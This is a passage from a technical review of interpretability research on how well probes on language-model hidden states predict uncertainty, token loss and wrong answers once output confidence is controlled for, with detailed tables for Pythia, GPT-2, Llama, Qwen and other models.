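*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) plots the entropy of logit-lens distributions against depth for 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. Each plotted curve is an average over 32 tokens that the model generated from a blank prompt. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell only near the end. Models from the same family had similar curves once depth was rescaled to a common length.

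The low entropy in early Llama layers probably results from applying the unembedding to states that do not yet suit it. It can hardly reflect real certainty about the next token, because attention has only begun to add context at that point. So the shape of an entropy profile does not show from which layers a probe could recover the final entropy.

The entropy profile describes the provisional distribution fairly well. Ali and colleagues counted how many tokens it takes to cover 60% of the probability at each layer. Across four models, changes in that count from one layer to the next had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy. They call a rise in entropy "expansion" of the candidate set and a fall "pruning".

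Profiles also vary with the task. A nearest-neighbour classifier used them to distinguish prompts that asked the model to continue a story, count words or give the main idea, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.98. Averaging profiles over mixed text could therefore hide large differences between kinds of text.

Ali and colleagues then skipped selected layers while models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of four Gemma models, skipping layers with large rises hurt accuracy more than skipping layers with large falls, while the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B showed the opposite. The comparison condition skipped random layers, so it did not control for depth. If the largest rise in Llama always comes early, as its average profile suggests, the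 drop to chance may only show that the model depends heavily on an early layer.

An earlier paper, *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024), used the logit lens to measure GPT-2 XL's loss on the correct last word of 330 English idioms at each of the model's 48 layers. The median loss fell at almost every layer, whether or not the model's final prediction was correct, but it ended much higher when the prediction was wrong.

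Brothers and colleagues also measured the loss on whichever word the model chose. At the last layer, this loss averaged 0.43 for correct answers and 1.91 for incorrect ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.92. Because the model always chose its most likely word, this loss is the negative log of the highest output probability, and so depends only on the model's output confidence. The result shows that GPT-2 XL's confidence is a good guide to whether its answers on idioms are correct, but not that the speed at which earlier layers settle adds anything.

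In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the intermediate layers. At each layer, they computed provisional entropy, the rank and loss of the generated token, and a few related features. They then trained a random forest, a nonlinear classifier, on the features from all layers to predict whether the model had answered a question correctly. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 73% to 78% across six models. For three Llama models they tried both lenses, and the results differed by no more than half a percentage point. Better alignment with the final distribution apparently makes little difference to error detection, at least when the classifier can learn to correct for misalignment.

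These accuracies are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. For Llama 3 8B, the logit-lens features reached 78.2%, while always guessing the more common outcome gave 69.9% and asking the model to rate its own answer gave 78.9%. Raw hidden states from the best layer did better than the lens features on the Gemma model and both Qwen models, but worse on the three Llama models. The forest receives every layer at once, so its overall accuracy does not show at which layer uncertainty becomes readable.

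### An information peak before the last layer

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, report a clearer peak. Their method, InfoRidge, estimates the mutual information between a layer's hidden states and the actual next tokens. In GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on number sequences, the estimate rises from 0.08 at layer 1 to 0.33 at layers 10 and 11, then falls to 0.15 at layer 12.

The estimator compares similarities. It takes N texts and collects the hidden state at the last position of each, along with the embedding of the correct next token. After scaling every vector to length 1, it fills an N × N matrix with the similarity exp(−d²/2) between each pair of hidden states, where d is the distance between them. It builds a second matrix the same way for the next-token embeddings, and a third by multiplying the first two entry by entry. The estimate combines the matrix entropies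 of all three, computed from their eigenvalues as in *Layer by Layer*:

I = H(states) + H(tokens) − H(product).

It is high when texts with similar hidden states also tend to have similar next tokens and both sets of vectors are well spread out.

If the last state still identifies the prompt, as the injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies, true mutual information should not fall like this. The estimate can still fall, even if a linear probe does equally well before and after the drop.

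In a small example, half the texts continue with token A and half with token B, and the two tokens' embeddings are at right angles. All the A texts share one hidden state and all the B texts share another. The estimated mutual information is 0.56 nats if the two states are also at right angles, but 0.04 nats if they are 10 degrees apart. In both cases the true value is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a linear classifier separates the texts perfectly. A late layer that adds a large shared component to every state would reduce the angle between the states and so lower the estimate.

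Chang and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that something similar may be happening. They decoded an answer from the fine-tuned GPT-2 after each layer. Between layers 11 and 12, the estimate fell by more than half, but overall accuracy fell only from 71.7% to 70.5%.

They interpret the peak as the point where the network moves from general features to memorised ones, because accuracy on unfamiliar sequences declines in the last layers. Most of that decline came between layers 10 and 11, where accuracy dropped from 56.9% to 42.9% while the estimate stayed at 0.33. The estimate did fall from layer 11 to layer 12, but accuracy dropped only another 1.5 points.

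Whether and where the estimate peaks also depends on the setting. In GPT-2 cut down to 8 layers and fine-tuned on a reasoning task, the estimate rose all the way to the final layer. With 9 layers, it had a shallow peak. When Chang and colleagues deliberately overfitted a Llama model, the estimate rose again in the final layers. In a summarisation test on two models without fine-tuning, where the target was the whole reference summary, the peak moved to the early and intermediate layers. The general trend held when two other similarity functions replaced the Gaussian one, but these also compare vectors by their geometry.

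An earlier result based on linear regression has no late decline. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024) fits a regression for the next token at each layer and records the share of variance left unexplained. This share shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each layer, and the correlation between its logarithm and the layer number ranges from −0.983 to −0.997. This measure is the more relevant one for linear decodability, although it concerns which token comes next, not how uncertain the model is.

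### Predicting errors from many layers at once

Two further methods use hidden states to predict whether a multiple-choice answer is correct, which is a different target from entropy.

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, start from the idea that a layer may transform its input differently when the model is about to be wrong. For each hidden-state coordinate, they fit a Bayesian linear regression that uses one layer's state to predict the change made by the next layer. They fit one regression on questions the model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. For a new question, they compute the likelihood of the observed change under each regression. The log ratio of these likelihoods becomes a feature, and a sparse logistic regression combines up to 100 features from across the network into one score.

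The table gives AUROC on MMLU. The last three columns also use output confidence, and the last two show the best of several variants.

| Model | Output confidence alone | With raw hidden states | With Bayesian regressions | With simple Gaussian fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8089 | 0.8112 | 0.8119 | 0.8121 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6498 | 0.8289 | 0.8291 | 0.8292 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.7905 | 0.7947 | 0.7956 | 0.7966 |
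| SmolLM3-3B | 0.7430 | 0.7694 | 0.7700 | 0.7725 |

Hidden states help a lot on Qwen3-8B, where output confidence is a poor guide, and very little on Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B. The Bayesian regressions add less than 0.001 to the raw states. The simple Gaussian fits, which don't use the previous layer and only compare each coordinate's usual values on correct and incorrect answers, do at least as well. The answer to the title's question is a qualified yes, but little suggests that the method works because it models the step from one layer to the next. Dakhmouche and colleagues do not identify a best layer.

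In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) summarise the path a prediction takes through the network. At the position where the model answers, they record the output m(l) of each layer's feed-forward block and the running sum s(l) of these outputs. From these they compute eleven features per layer, two of which are numerically identical. One feature is the cosine between successive outputs, which is low when the path turns sharply. Another is the length of s(l) divided by the summed lengths of the outputs so far, which is 1 for a straight path and near 0 when the outputs cancel. A sparse logistic regression uses all the features, and the product of each with output confidence, to predict whether the answer is wrong.

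Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models on five datasets. They measured AURC, the error rate among the answers kept after discarding the least certain ones, averaged over every possible cutoff. Lower is better. The probe had a lower AURC than output confidence in 41 of 45 model-dataset pairs, with the largest gains where output confidence performed worst. It still had a lower AURC in 35 pairs when output confidence was not one of its inputs.

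On HaluSum, a summarisation dataset, the probe cut Llama-3.1-8B's AURC from 42.2 to 21.1. A larger nonlinear probe on the full hidden states reached 13.0, so the path features leave out much of the available signal there. But on Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU answers, the path features did slightly better than the full states (28.7 against 29.6). Eusebi and colleagues fitted each probe to one model and one dataset. In preliminary tests on datasets left out of training, the probes only sometimes beat output confidence.

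The most useful layers varied with the task. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest weights on HaluSum were in the last quarter of the network. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, the weights were smaller and more spread out, and the largest were a little past the middle.

A large weight at mid-depth does not mean that the error is predictable at mid-depth, because some features can't be computed until the model has run all its layers. Several compare each layer with the end of the path, for instance through the cosine between s(l) and the final sum. Others divide by the average or total length of all the steps.

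### Why the peaks differ

| Source | Quantity measured | Method | Where it peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* | Logit given to the token just read | Least squares at each layer | Second half, with a drop at the last layer |
| *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?* | Entropy of the coming prediction | Correlation with the first principal component | Nearly flat from layer 6 to layer 12 of GPT-2 small |
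| Lombardo and colleagues | Model's eventual top token | Trained affine lens | Rises with depth |
| Ali and colleagues | Entropy of the provisional distribution | Logit lens | Early layers in GPT models, middle plateau in Llama models |
| Brothers and colleagues | Loss on the correct word | Logit lens | Loss falls almost steadily to the last layer |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the answer is correct | Random forest on lens features | Combines all layers |
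| Chang and colleagues | Information about the next token | Similarity matrices | Layers 10 and 11 of 12 in GPT-2 small, earlier in summarisation |
| *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* | Next token | Linear regression at each layer | Last layer |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | Whether the answer is correct | Sparse probe on many layers | No best layer reported |
| Eusebi and colleagues | Whether the answer is wrong | Sparse probe on path features | Last quarter on HaluSum, just past the middle on CosmosQA |

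The difference in target probably explains why Drori's scores drop at the last layer while the correlation with entropy in GPT-2 small does not. After the last layer, no block remains to use information about the previous prediction, and the state only has to produce logits for the next token. The two tests also used different models and scores, so this explanation would need to be tested on a single model with both targets.

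The peaks that Ali and colleagues found mark the layers where the provisional distribution is most spread out, not the layers where a probe is most accurate. A plateau in a Llama model is therefore compatible with any pattern of probe accuracy across layers for final entropy. Controlling for output confidence also changes the target, because the probe must then predict the part of the loss that confidence doesn't explain, and the best layer for that can be different.

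InfoRidge and the regression law both concern the next token, so a difference in targets doesn't explain why they conflict. The more likely causes are the similarity-based estimator and the fine-tuning of the InfoRidge models. A difference in targets also doesn't explain the variation that Eusebi and colleagues found within Qwen2.5-14B, where the dataset changed but the model, target and probe design did not.

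## What remains after output confidence is accounted for

Token loss tends to be high where output confidence is low, so any probe that recovers confidence will also correlate with loss. A probe on a middle layer can therefore predict loss well without adding anything to what the final softmax already provides. To test whether hidden states contain more information about loss, researchers remove the part of the loss that can be predicted from the output and score the probe on the rest.

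### When a probe can beat the output

A model's predictive entropy is also its own estimate of its loss. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, ask when another predictor can improve on that estimate. They mainly study events with two outcomes. Suppose a model gives an outcome probability p, but in contexts of that kind the outcome occurs with frequency q. The expected loss is then

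H(p) + (q − p) H′(p),

where H(p) is the entropy and H′(p) is its slope, which for token loss equals ln((1 − p)/p). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the entropy is 0.325 nats but the expected loss is 0.764. The extra 0.439 comes entirely from the gap between p and q.

A loss predictor can therefore beat the entropy only by picking out groups of inputs on which the model's probabilities are wrong on average. Gollakota and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, except near p = 0.5, where the loss is about the same whichever outcome occurs. If the predictor works from the network's own hidden states, beating the entropy means that the network computed information that would have improved its output but isn't reflected in it. Training on next-token loss discourages this, so the predictor's advantage should be small in a well-trained model.

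Output confidence is an easier baseline to beat. The two distributions compared earlier both have a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are very different, so their average losses also differ if the probabilities are correct. A probe that distinguishes the two contexts will then predict loss better than confidence does, even though the model has made no error and its output distribution already shows the difference.

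### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

If q is now the true distribution of the next token and p is the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ q(v) ln p(v) = H(q) + Σ q(v) ln(q(v)/p(v)).

H(q) is the irreducible (or aleatoric) part, which remains no matter how good the model is. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra context or training would justify a prediction other than 50%. The other term is the reducible (or epistemic) part, which more training or better context could remove.

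The entropy of a model's output doesn't distinguish uncertainty inherent in the text from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. A model may spread its probability over twenty surnames because any of them could follow, or because it never learned the correct one.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty by using a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution. They counted a small model's uncertainty about a token as reducible if the large model was confident, and as roughly irreducible if the large model was also uncertain. They trained probes on the small model's hidden states to predict which case applied.

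The two models' entropies correlate strongly, so a probe could do well by recovering only the small model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes within narrow bands of that entropy, such as 2 to 3 bits. Each probe distinguished cases where the large model's entropy was close to zero from cases where it was in the same band as the small model's. They also balanced the two classes and the tokens immediately before the predicted one. The table gives AUROC for the 2-to-3-bit band, with all probes trained on Wikipedia articles.

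| Small and large model | Linear probe | Best threshold on small model's entropy | Same threshold after retraining the output layer | Linear probe tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Llama 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Middle layers worked best, and on the Llama pairs a nonlinear probe did no better than a linear one. The results are strong evidence that the small model's hidden states contain more information than its entropy does, but weaker evidence that this information is missing from its full output distribution, because two distributions with equal entropy can favour very different tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues observed that the tokens on which only the large model was confident tended to be dates, names and technical terms. A probe could therefore do well on Wikipedia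 by detecting an upcoming date, which would also be clear from the small model's list of likely tokens.

The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because it excluded every token on which the large model's entropy was between the two classes. When those tokens were included, accuracy for the Llama 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85% to 75%. The labels also reflect gaps in the large model's knowledge, because uncertainty about a fact that neither model has learned is labelled irreducible.

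A second method in the same paper needs no labels from a larger model. It puts one of the small model's candidate tokens into the context, repeats the prompt and measures how far the entropy falls, on the theory that a model is more likely to copy that token when it lacks knowledge. The AUROC was around 0.7 with Llama 7B but close to chance with Pythia.

### Carmichael's protocol

Carmichael's April 2026 preprint drops the larger model and compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. The procedure runs a frozen model over WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each position it stores the hidden state h at one layer, the output confidence, the activation norm ‖h‖ (the length of the hidden state) and the loss on the next token. A least-squares regression then predicts the loss from two of these numbers:

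predicted loss = a + b × confidence + c × ‖h‖.

The residual is the actual loss minus the loss predicted from the model's confidence and activation norm. Each position gets a binary label for whether its residual is positive, meaning that the model did worse than predicted. A linear probe learns to predict this label from h.

In the four models for which Carmichael reports the coefficients, b is close to −5. If a is 5 and the norm has no effect, the regression predicts a loss of 0.5 at a confidence of 0.9. The residual is then negative if the favoured token comes next, because the loss is 0.11, and positive if any other token does, because the loss is at least 2.3. At a confidence of 0.3, the predicted loss is 3.5, so the residual is positive only if the next token had a probability below about 0.03. The label therefore depends on whether the favoured token was wrong when confidence is high,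 and on whether a very unlikely token came next when confidence is low.

The target here is residual loss, not predictive entropy. A probe could recover the entropy accurately and still predict the residual poorly, because much of the residual depends on which token happened to come next.

The score is a partial rank correlation between the probe's output and the token loss on held-out text. With a single control z, the partial correlation between x and y is

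(r(x,y) − r(x,z) r(y,z)) / √((1 − r(x,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²)),

where each r is an ordinary correlation, computed here on ranks. Controlling for output confidence and activation norm gives the confidence-controlled score. For a stricter test, Carmichael trains a small neural network on the last hidden state and adds its prediction to the controls, which gives the output-controlled score.

### What the controls remove

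The table gives the scores for GPT-2 small.

| Controls | Rank correlation with token loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.514 |
| Activation norm | 0.514 |
| Output confidence | 0.289 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 |
| Confidence and norm, combined by a nonlinear network | 0.319 |
| Confidence, norm and predictive entropy | 0.211 |

Output confidence accounts for nearly all of the first drop, and the norm adds nothing. A more flexible nonlinear control for confidence removes slightly less than the linear one, so the remaining score doesn't seem to result from the linear control's crude fit. Adding entropy as a control removes another 27%, which was signal contained in the shape of the output distribution below the top token. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the same step removes more than half of what was left, from 0.240 to 0.103. Entropy should arguably be a standard control, since it is the expected loss under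 the model's own output distribution.

Even the 0.211 is not proof that GPT-2's probabilities are wrong. Entropy is the expected loss, but the label depends on how often the loss exceeds a threshold, and that frequency can differ between distributions with equal entropy.

GPT-2 small is also a favourable case. Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence and norm removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% in GPT-2 small to 75.8%. Studies that report only a raw correlation between a probe and token loss may therefore be mostly measuring output confidence.

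Carmichael also tried to divide GPT-2's raw correlation among four controls: confidence, entropy, token frequency, and the hidden state's distance from the average. Together they explained about 67% of it. Each control's share is hard to establish because the controls overlap. Entropy's share ranged from 5% to 36%, and confidence's from −2% to 26%, depending on the order in which the controls entered the calculation.

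The confidence-controlled score for GPT-2 small is positive at every layer and peaks at 0.288 at layer 8 of 12. (The 0.289 in the table comes from a separate analysis.) The peak is shallow, and another run, with twenty fits of the probe, peaked at layer 11 with a score of 0.282. In fifteen models from six families, excluding two Llama models with low scores throughout, the best layer was between 18% and 81% of the way up the network, and in twelve of the fifteen it was between 61% and 81%. The selection procedure made very late peaks less likely because it shortlisted at most one layer beyond 80% of the depth.

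### Is the remainder independent of the output?

Adding the last-layer predictor to the controls reduces GPT-2's score at layer 8 from 0.288 to 0.140. Carmichael concludes that the signal is partly independent of the output.

Strictly speaking, the layer-8 probe's remaining signal can't be independent of the last hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this state almost surely identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the probe's output. The 0.140 means only that the predictors Carmichael tried did not extract everything the layer-8 probe did. Carmichael usually words the claim this way, but the preprint's abstract states more broadly that output-side readouts "cannot recover the residual".

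A correlation can also survive when both predictors are noisy estimates of the same quantity. Suppose this is true of the layer-8 probe and the last-layer predictor, and that they are equally noisy. Each correlates at 0.29 with the loss, and they correlate at 0.5 with each other. By the formula above, the probe's partial correlation is still about 0.17, even though both predictors carry the same kind of information. It remains positive because averaging two noisy estimates predicts the loss better than using one alone.

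Carmichael varied the width of the last-layer network on Qwen 2.5 7B, and this had little effect on the output-controlled score. That makes it less likely that the network was too small, but it doesn't rule out errors that more width wouldn't fix, such as those from limited training data. The theory of Gollakota and colleagues suggests a more demanding test, which is to correct GPT-2's probabilities with the layer-8 probe and see whether its loss on new text falls.

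### The circularity objection

Carmichael builds the target by removing confidence and norm from the loss, then scores the probe with a correlation that controls for the same two quantities. The high scores might therefore come from how the target is constructed. The preprint reports six checks that address this possibility.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit the regression on separate documents | Scores for four models change by at most 0.017 |
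| Replace the probe with hand-designed statistics of the hidden states | The statistics fail to predict the target |
| Run the same procedure on Llama 3.2 3B | Score of only 0.091 |
| Train the probe on C4, a large collection of web pages, with Qwen 2.5 7B | Score of −0.029 |
| Use probes with random weights | Scores near zero |
| Shuffle the labels on GPT-2 small | Average score near zero |

These six checks make it very unlikely that the target would produce a signal no matter which hidden states the probe uses. But they don't address the more serious form of the objection, that two controls are too few and the probe recovers some other property of the output, because all six use the same two controls. The entropy control and the last-layer predictor are better evidence on that point.

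The C4 result is hard to count in the method's favour, because training the probe on this corpus of ordinary web pages gave scores below 0.05 in six of the seven models tested. A probe trained on WikiText worked on C4 in most of the models, so those models' hidden states on C4 must contain a usable signal that training on C4 failed to recover. Carmichael attributes the failure to noisier labels on such varied text.

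### Transfer to other text and to questions

Probes trained on WikiText kept between 45% and 75% of their confidence-controlled score when tested on C4. For GPT-2 small, the score rose from 0.288 on WikiText to 0.539 on Python code, but fell to 0.086 on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. Carmichael suggests that the probe detects structural difficulty, such as whether a bracket is about to close, and that code has more of it. If so, a large part of the signal may reflect what kind of token comes next.

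To measure the probe's practical value, Carmichael counted the errors that it flags and output confidence misses. Any token with a loss above the median counts as an error, so half of all tokens are errors. When each method flags the 20% of tokens it ranks as most suspect, 14.9% of errors in GPT-2 are caught only by the probe.

Chance would produce most of this result. At a 20% flag rate, a random ranker also flags 20% of the errors. Confidence misses about 65% of those, so the random ranker alone catches 13.0% of all errors. The probe alone catches 14.9%, an advantage of 1.9 percentage points. At a 10% flag rate, the probe alone catches 10.8% and the random ranker 8.1%, an advantage of 2.7 points.

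Output confidence is also an important baseline for question answering. Carmichael applied probes trained on WikiText, without further training, to the answers of three instruction-tuned models on three datasets: SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). At a 20% flag rate, 10.9% to 13.4% of wrong answers were flagged by the probe but not by confidence in seven of the nine model-dataset combinations. The other two were Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (6.6%) and on MedQA (4.1%). Confidence was more precise than the probe at every flag rate.

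Carmichael did not compute a random baseline for these tasks, but the reported error rate is enough for a rough estimate for Qwen 2.5 7B on MedQA. The model got 40% of the questions wrong, so flagging 20% of the questions by confidence could catch at most half of the errors, or a fifth if the confidence score were useless. A random ranker would therefore add between 10% and 16%. The probe added 13.4%, which could be entirely due to chance.

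The probe clearly failed on confidently wrong answers in TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.499 for Qwen, 0.568 for Mistral and 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini, where 0.5 is chance. One would expect this from a probe trained on token loss. A model that repeats a misconception common in written text is predicting that text well, so there may be no unusual loss to detect.

### Probes trained on correctness

Detecting false answers may require probes trained on whether answers are correct, but even these often do not clearly outperform output confidence. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a hallucination probe scored slightly higher than output confidence on GPT-2 small, with an AUROC of 0.677 against 0.645. Output confidence scored higher on GPT-2 XL, at 0.730 against 0.705, and on Pythia-6.9B, by 0.157. The comparison favored the probes, since each probe's score is the best across five token positions.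 The probes do have the advantage of working before the model generates an answer.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a smaller gap between probe and baseline on a related target, whether a model is prone to shortcuts on physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a fitted entropy baseline, but with only 135 problem families, the 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding hidden states to a model that combined all the other predictors raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, and the interval for that gain just included zero. Dakhmouche and colleagues' results on MMLU were similarly mixed.

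Such probes can use shortcuts other than confidence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of a chain of reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem also predict correctness. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) guards against some shortcuts by keeping every version of a test problem out of the training data and, separately, by training on four types of error and testing on a fifth.

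*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 kinds of probe input under matched conditions, using five models and seven question-answering datasets. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear probes on hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled answers gave most of the benefit. Adding output probability or entropy to the hidden states reliably improved the results. This suggests that the two complement each other, although combining two noisy estimates of the same quantity would also improve results.

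Probes performed worse on questions from another dataset, and the drop was largest when the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Hidden states lost much of their advantage over other inputs. The inputs that transferred better included a measure of dispersion inside the network and the ten largest softmax probabilities. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

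Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. On Qwen3-8B, some of these probes were among the best methods tested. On Gemma and Llama, methods that needed no training were often as good or better. Some probes performed close to chance in particular subject areas, and some confident errors still went undetected.

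Neither transfer study establishes that, on unfamiliar tasks, hidden states can reveal wrong answers that can't be detected from the output. Carmichael controls for output confidence but has no random baseline on question answering. Srey and colleagues use AUROC, which has a known chance level, but don't test how much of a hidden-state probe's score remains once confidence is held fixed.

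## How architecture and training change the readout

GPT-2 small has a confidence-controlled score of 0.288, while Llama 3.2 3B scores 0.091 under the same protocol. The two models differ in size, training data, tokenizer and design, so the comparison doesn't show why their scores differ. Carmichael argues that the main cause is architecture, in particular the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which each retrieve information from earlier positions separately. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models built for this kind of comparison.

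### What the Pythia models share

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight processed the same 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of English datasets, in the same order and with the same tokenizer. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell to a tenth of its peak in every run. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model, so researchers can fit probes at many stages of training.

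The comparison is only partly controlled, because depth, head count, width and peak learning rate all change with model size. The peak learning rate is about eight times higher in the smallest model than in the two largest.

Biderman and colleagues used the same batch size, about 2.1 million tokens, for every model in the current suite, although Carmichael writes that batch size also varies. A preliminary release used batches twice that size for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, but Carmichael's 1.4B checkpoints can't come from that release because they include step 256, which only the current suite has.

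### Scores at the end of training

Each score below is Carmichael's average over seven fits of the probe at the best layer.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Hidden size | Peak learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Confidence-controlled score | Output-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 10.0 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 6.0 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
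| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 3.0 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated data | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 1.6 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 1.2 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads all score about 0.10, and the other six score between 0.21 and 0.38. In the 410M and 1.4B models the score is low at every layer, so choosing a different layer would not help. Carmichael calls this "observability collapse", although some signal remains. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.106 with the real labels and at most 0.051 across ten runs with shuffled labels.

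Width does not explain the pattern. The 512- and 768-dimensional models have the highest scores, but the 1,024-dimensional model is near the bottom, and the two 2,048-dimensional designs score 0.246 and 0.106. Across the eight sizes, the rank correlation between width and score is about −0.36, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

The two smallest models may score well partly because their outputs are poor. In Gollakota and colleagues' theory, a probe can beat the output only where the model's probabilities could be improved. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that small Pythia models get worse at some tasks later in training, and links this to earlier work suggesting that a narrow hidden state limits what the output matrix can express. If so, useful information could stay in the hidden states without reaching the output. This is speculative, and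 it doesn't explain why the 160M model scores higher than the 70M one.

The probes' target was residual loss, so a low score here also doesn't mean that predictive entropy is hard to decode. The 410M probe's correlation with loss is only 0.175 before any controls, compared with 0.514 for GPT-2 small. Controlling for confidence and norm removes 39% of the 410M probe's correlation, slightly less than the 44% removed in GPT-2, so its score is low because the correlation was already weak before the controls. Adding entropy to the controls reduces the correlation to 0.035.

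Linear probes can work for other targets on models of this shape. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted them to a weighted mixture of all layers for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and named entities. In the 410M models, accuracy rose quickly until about training step 10,000, then stayed fairly stable on most tasks. The failure therefore seems to be specific to Carmichael's target.

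### Scores during training

Carmichael also fitted new probes at each of ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B and 1.4B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Training step | 1B score | 1B perplexity | 1.4B score | 1.4B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,424.9 | 0.297 | 1,660.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139.4 | 0.314 | 136.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.288 | 62.6 | 0.231 | 61.8 |
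| 4,000 | 0.226 | 41.0 | 0.254 | 40.3 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 32.3 | 0.156 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

Both models' scores start high and dip near step 16,000. The 1B model's score recovers by step 32,000 and ends at 0.246. The 1.4B model's score recovers only briefly, at step 64,000, and ends at 0.106, even though that model predicts text better. Its output-controlled score falls from 0.113 at step 1,000 to 0.003 at the end, while the 1B model's rises from 0.099 to 0.120. Carmichael concludes that both designs can form the signal but that training erases it in the 1.4B model.

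That conclusion assumes that the early and late scores reflect the same signal. At step 256 both models have a perplexity above 1,400, so they have learned very little. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that language models at this stage rely mainly on how common each token is. Such a model gives similar distributions in every context, so its output confidence varies little and controlling for it removes little. A probe could then score well just by recognising the current token. The score would fall as the model learned to use this information in its output. Each checkpoint has its own probe, so the trajectory is consistent with either this explanation or the loss of a more sophisticated signal.

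The scores also keep changing late in training. Carmichael treats 0.15 as the detection floor and about 0.21 as the start of the healthy range. By that standard, the 1.4B model was in the healthy range at step 64,000, and the 1B model was just below it at step 128,000. The final ranking therefore depends somewhat on when training stopped.

Part of the final gap might come from the 1.4B model's better predictions. At step 64,000, when its perplexity was 20.6, it scored 0.214, not far below the 1B model's final 0.246 at the same perplexity. But better predictions can't explain the whole gap, because at a perplexity of about 25, the 1.4B model scored 0.123 and the 1B model 0.252.

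### Comparisons between model families

Carmichael ran the same protocol on models from six other families. These comparisons are observational because the families differ in data, tokenizer, training procedure and many design details.

| Family | Confidence-controlled score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes from 124M to 1.5B | 0.288 to 0.296 |
| Qwen 2.5, six sizes from 0.5B to 32B | 0.214 to 0.275 |
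| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.300 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.388 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.191 |

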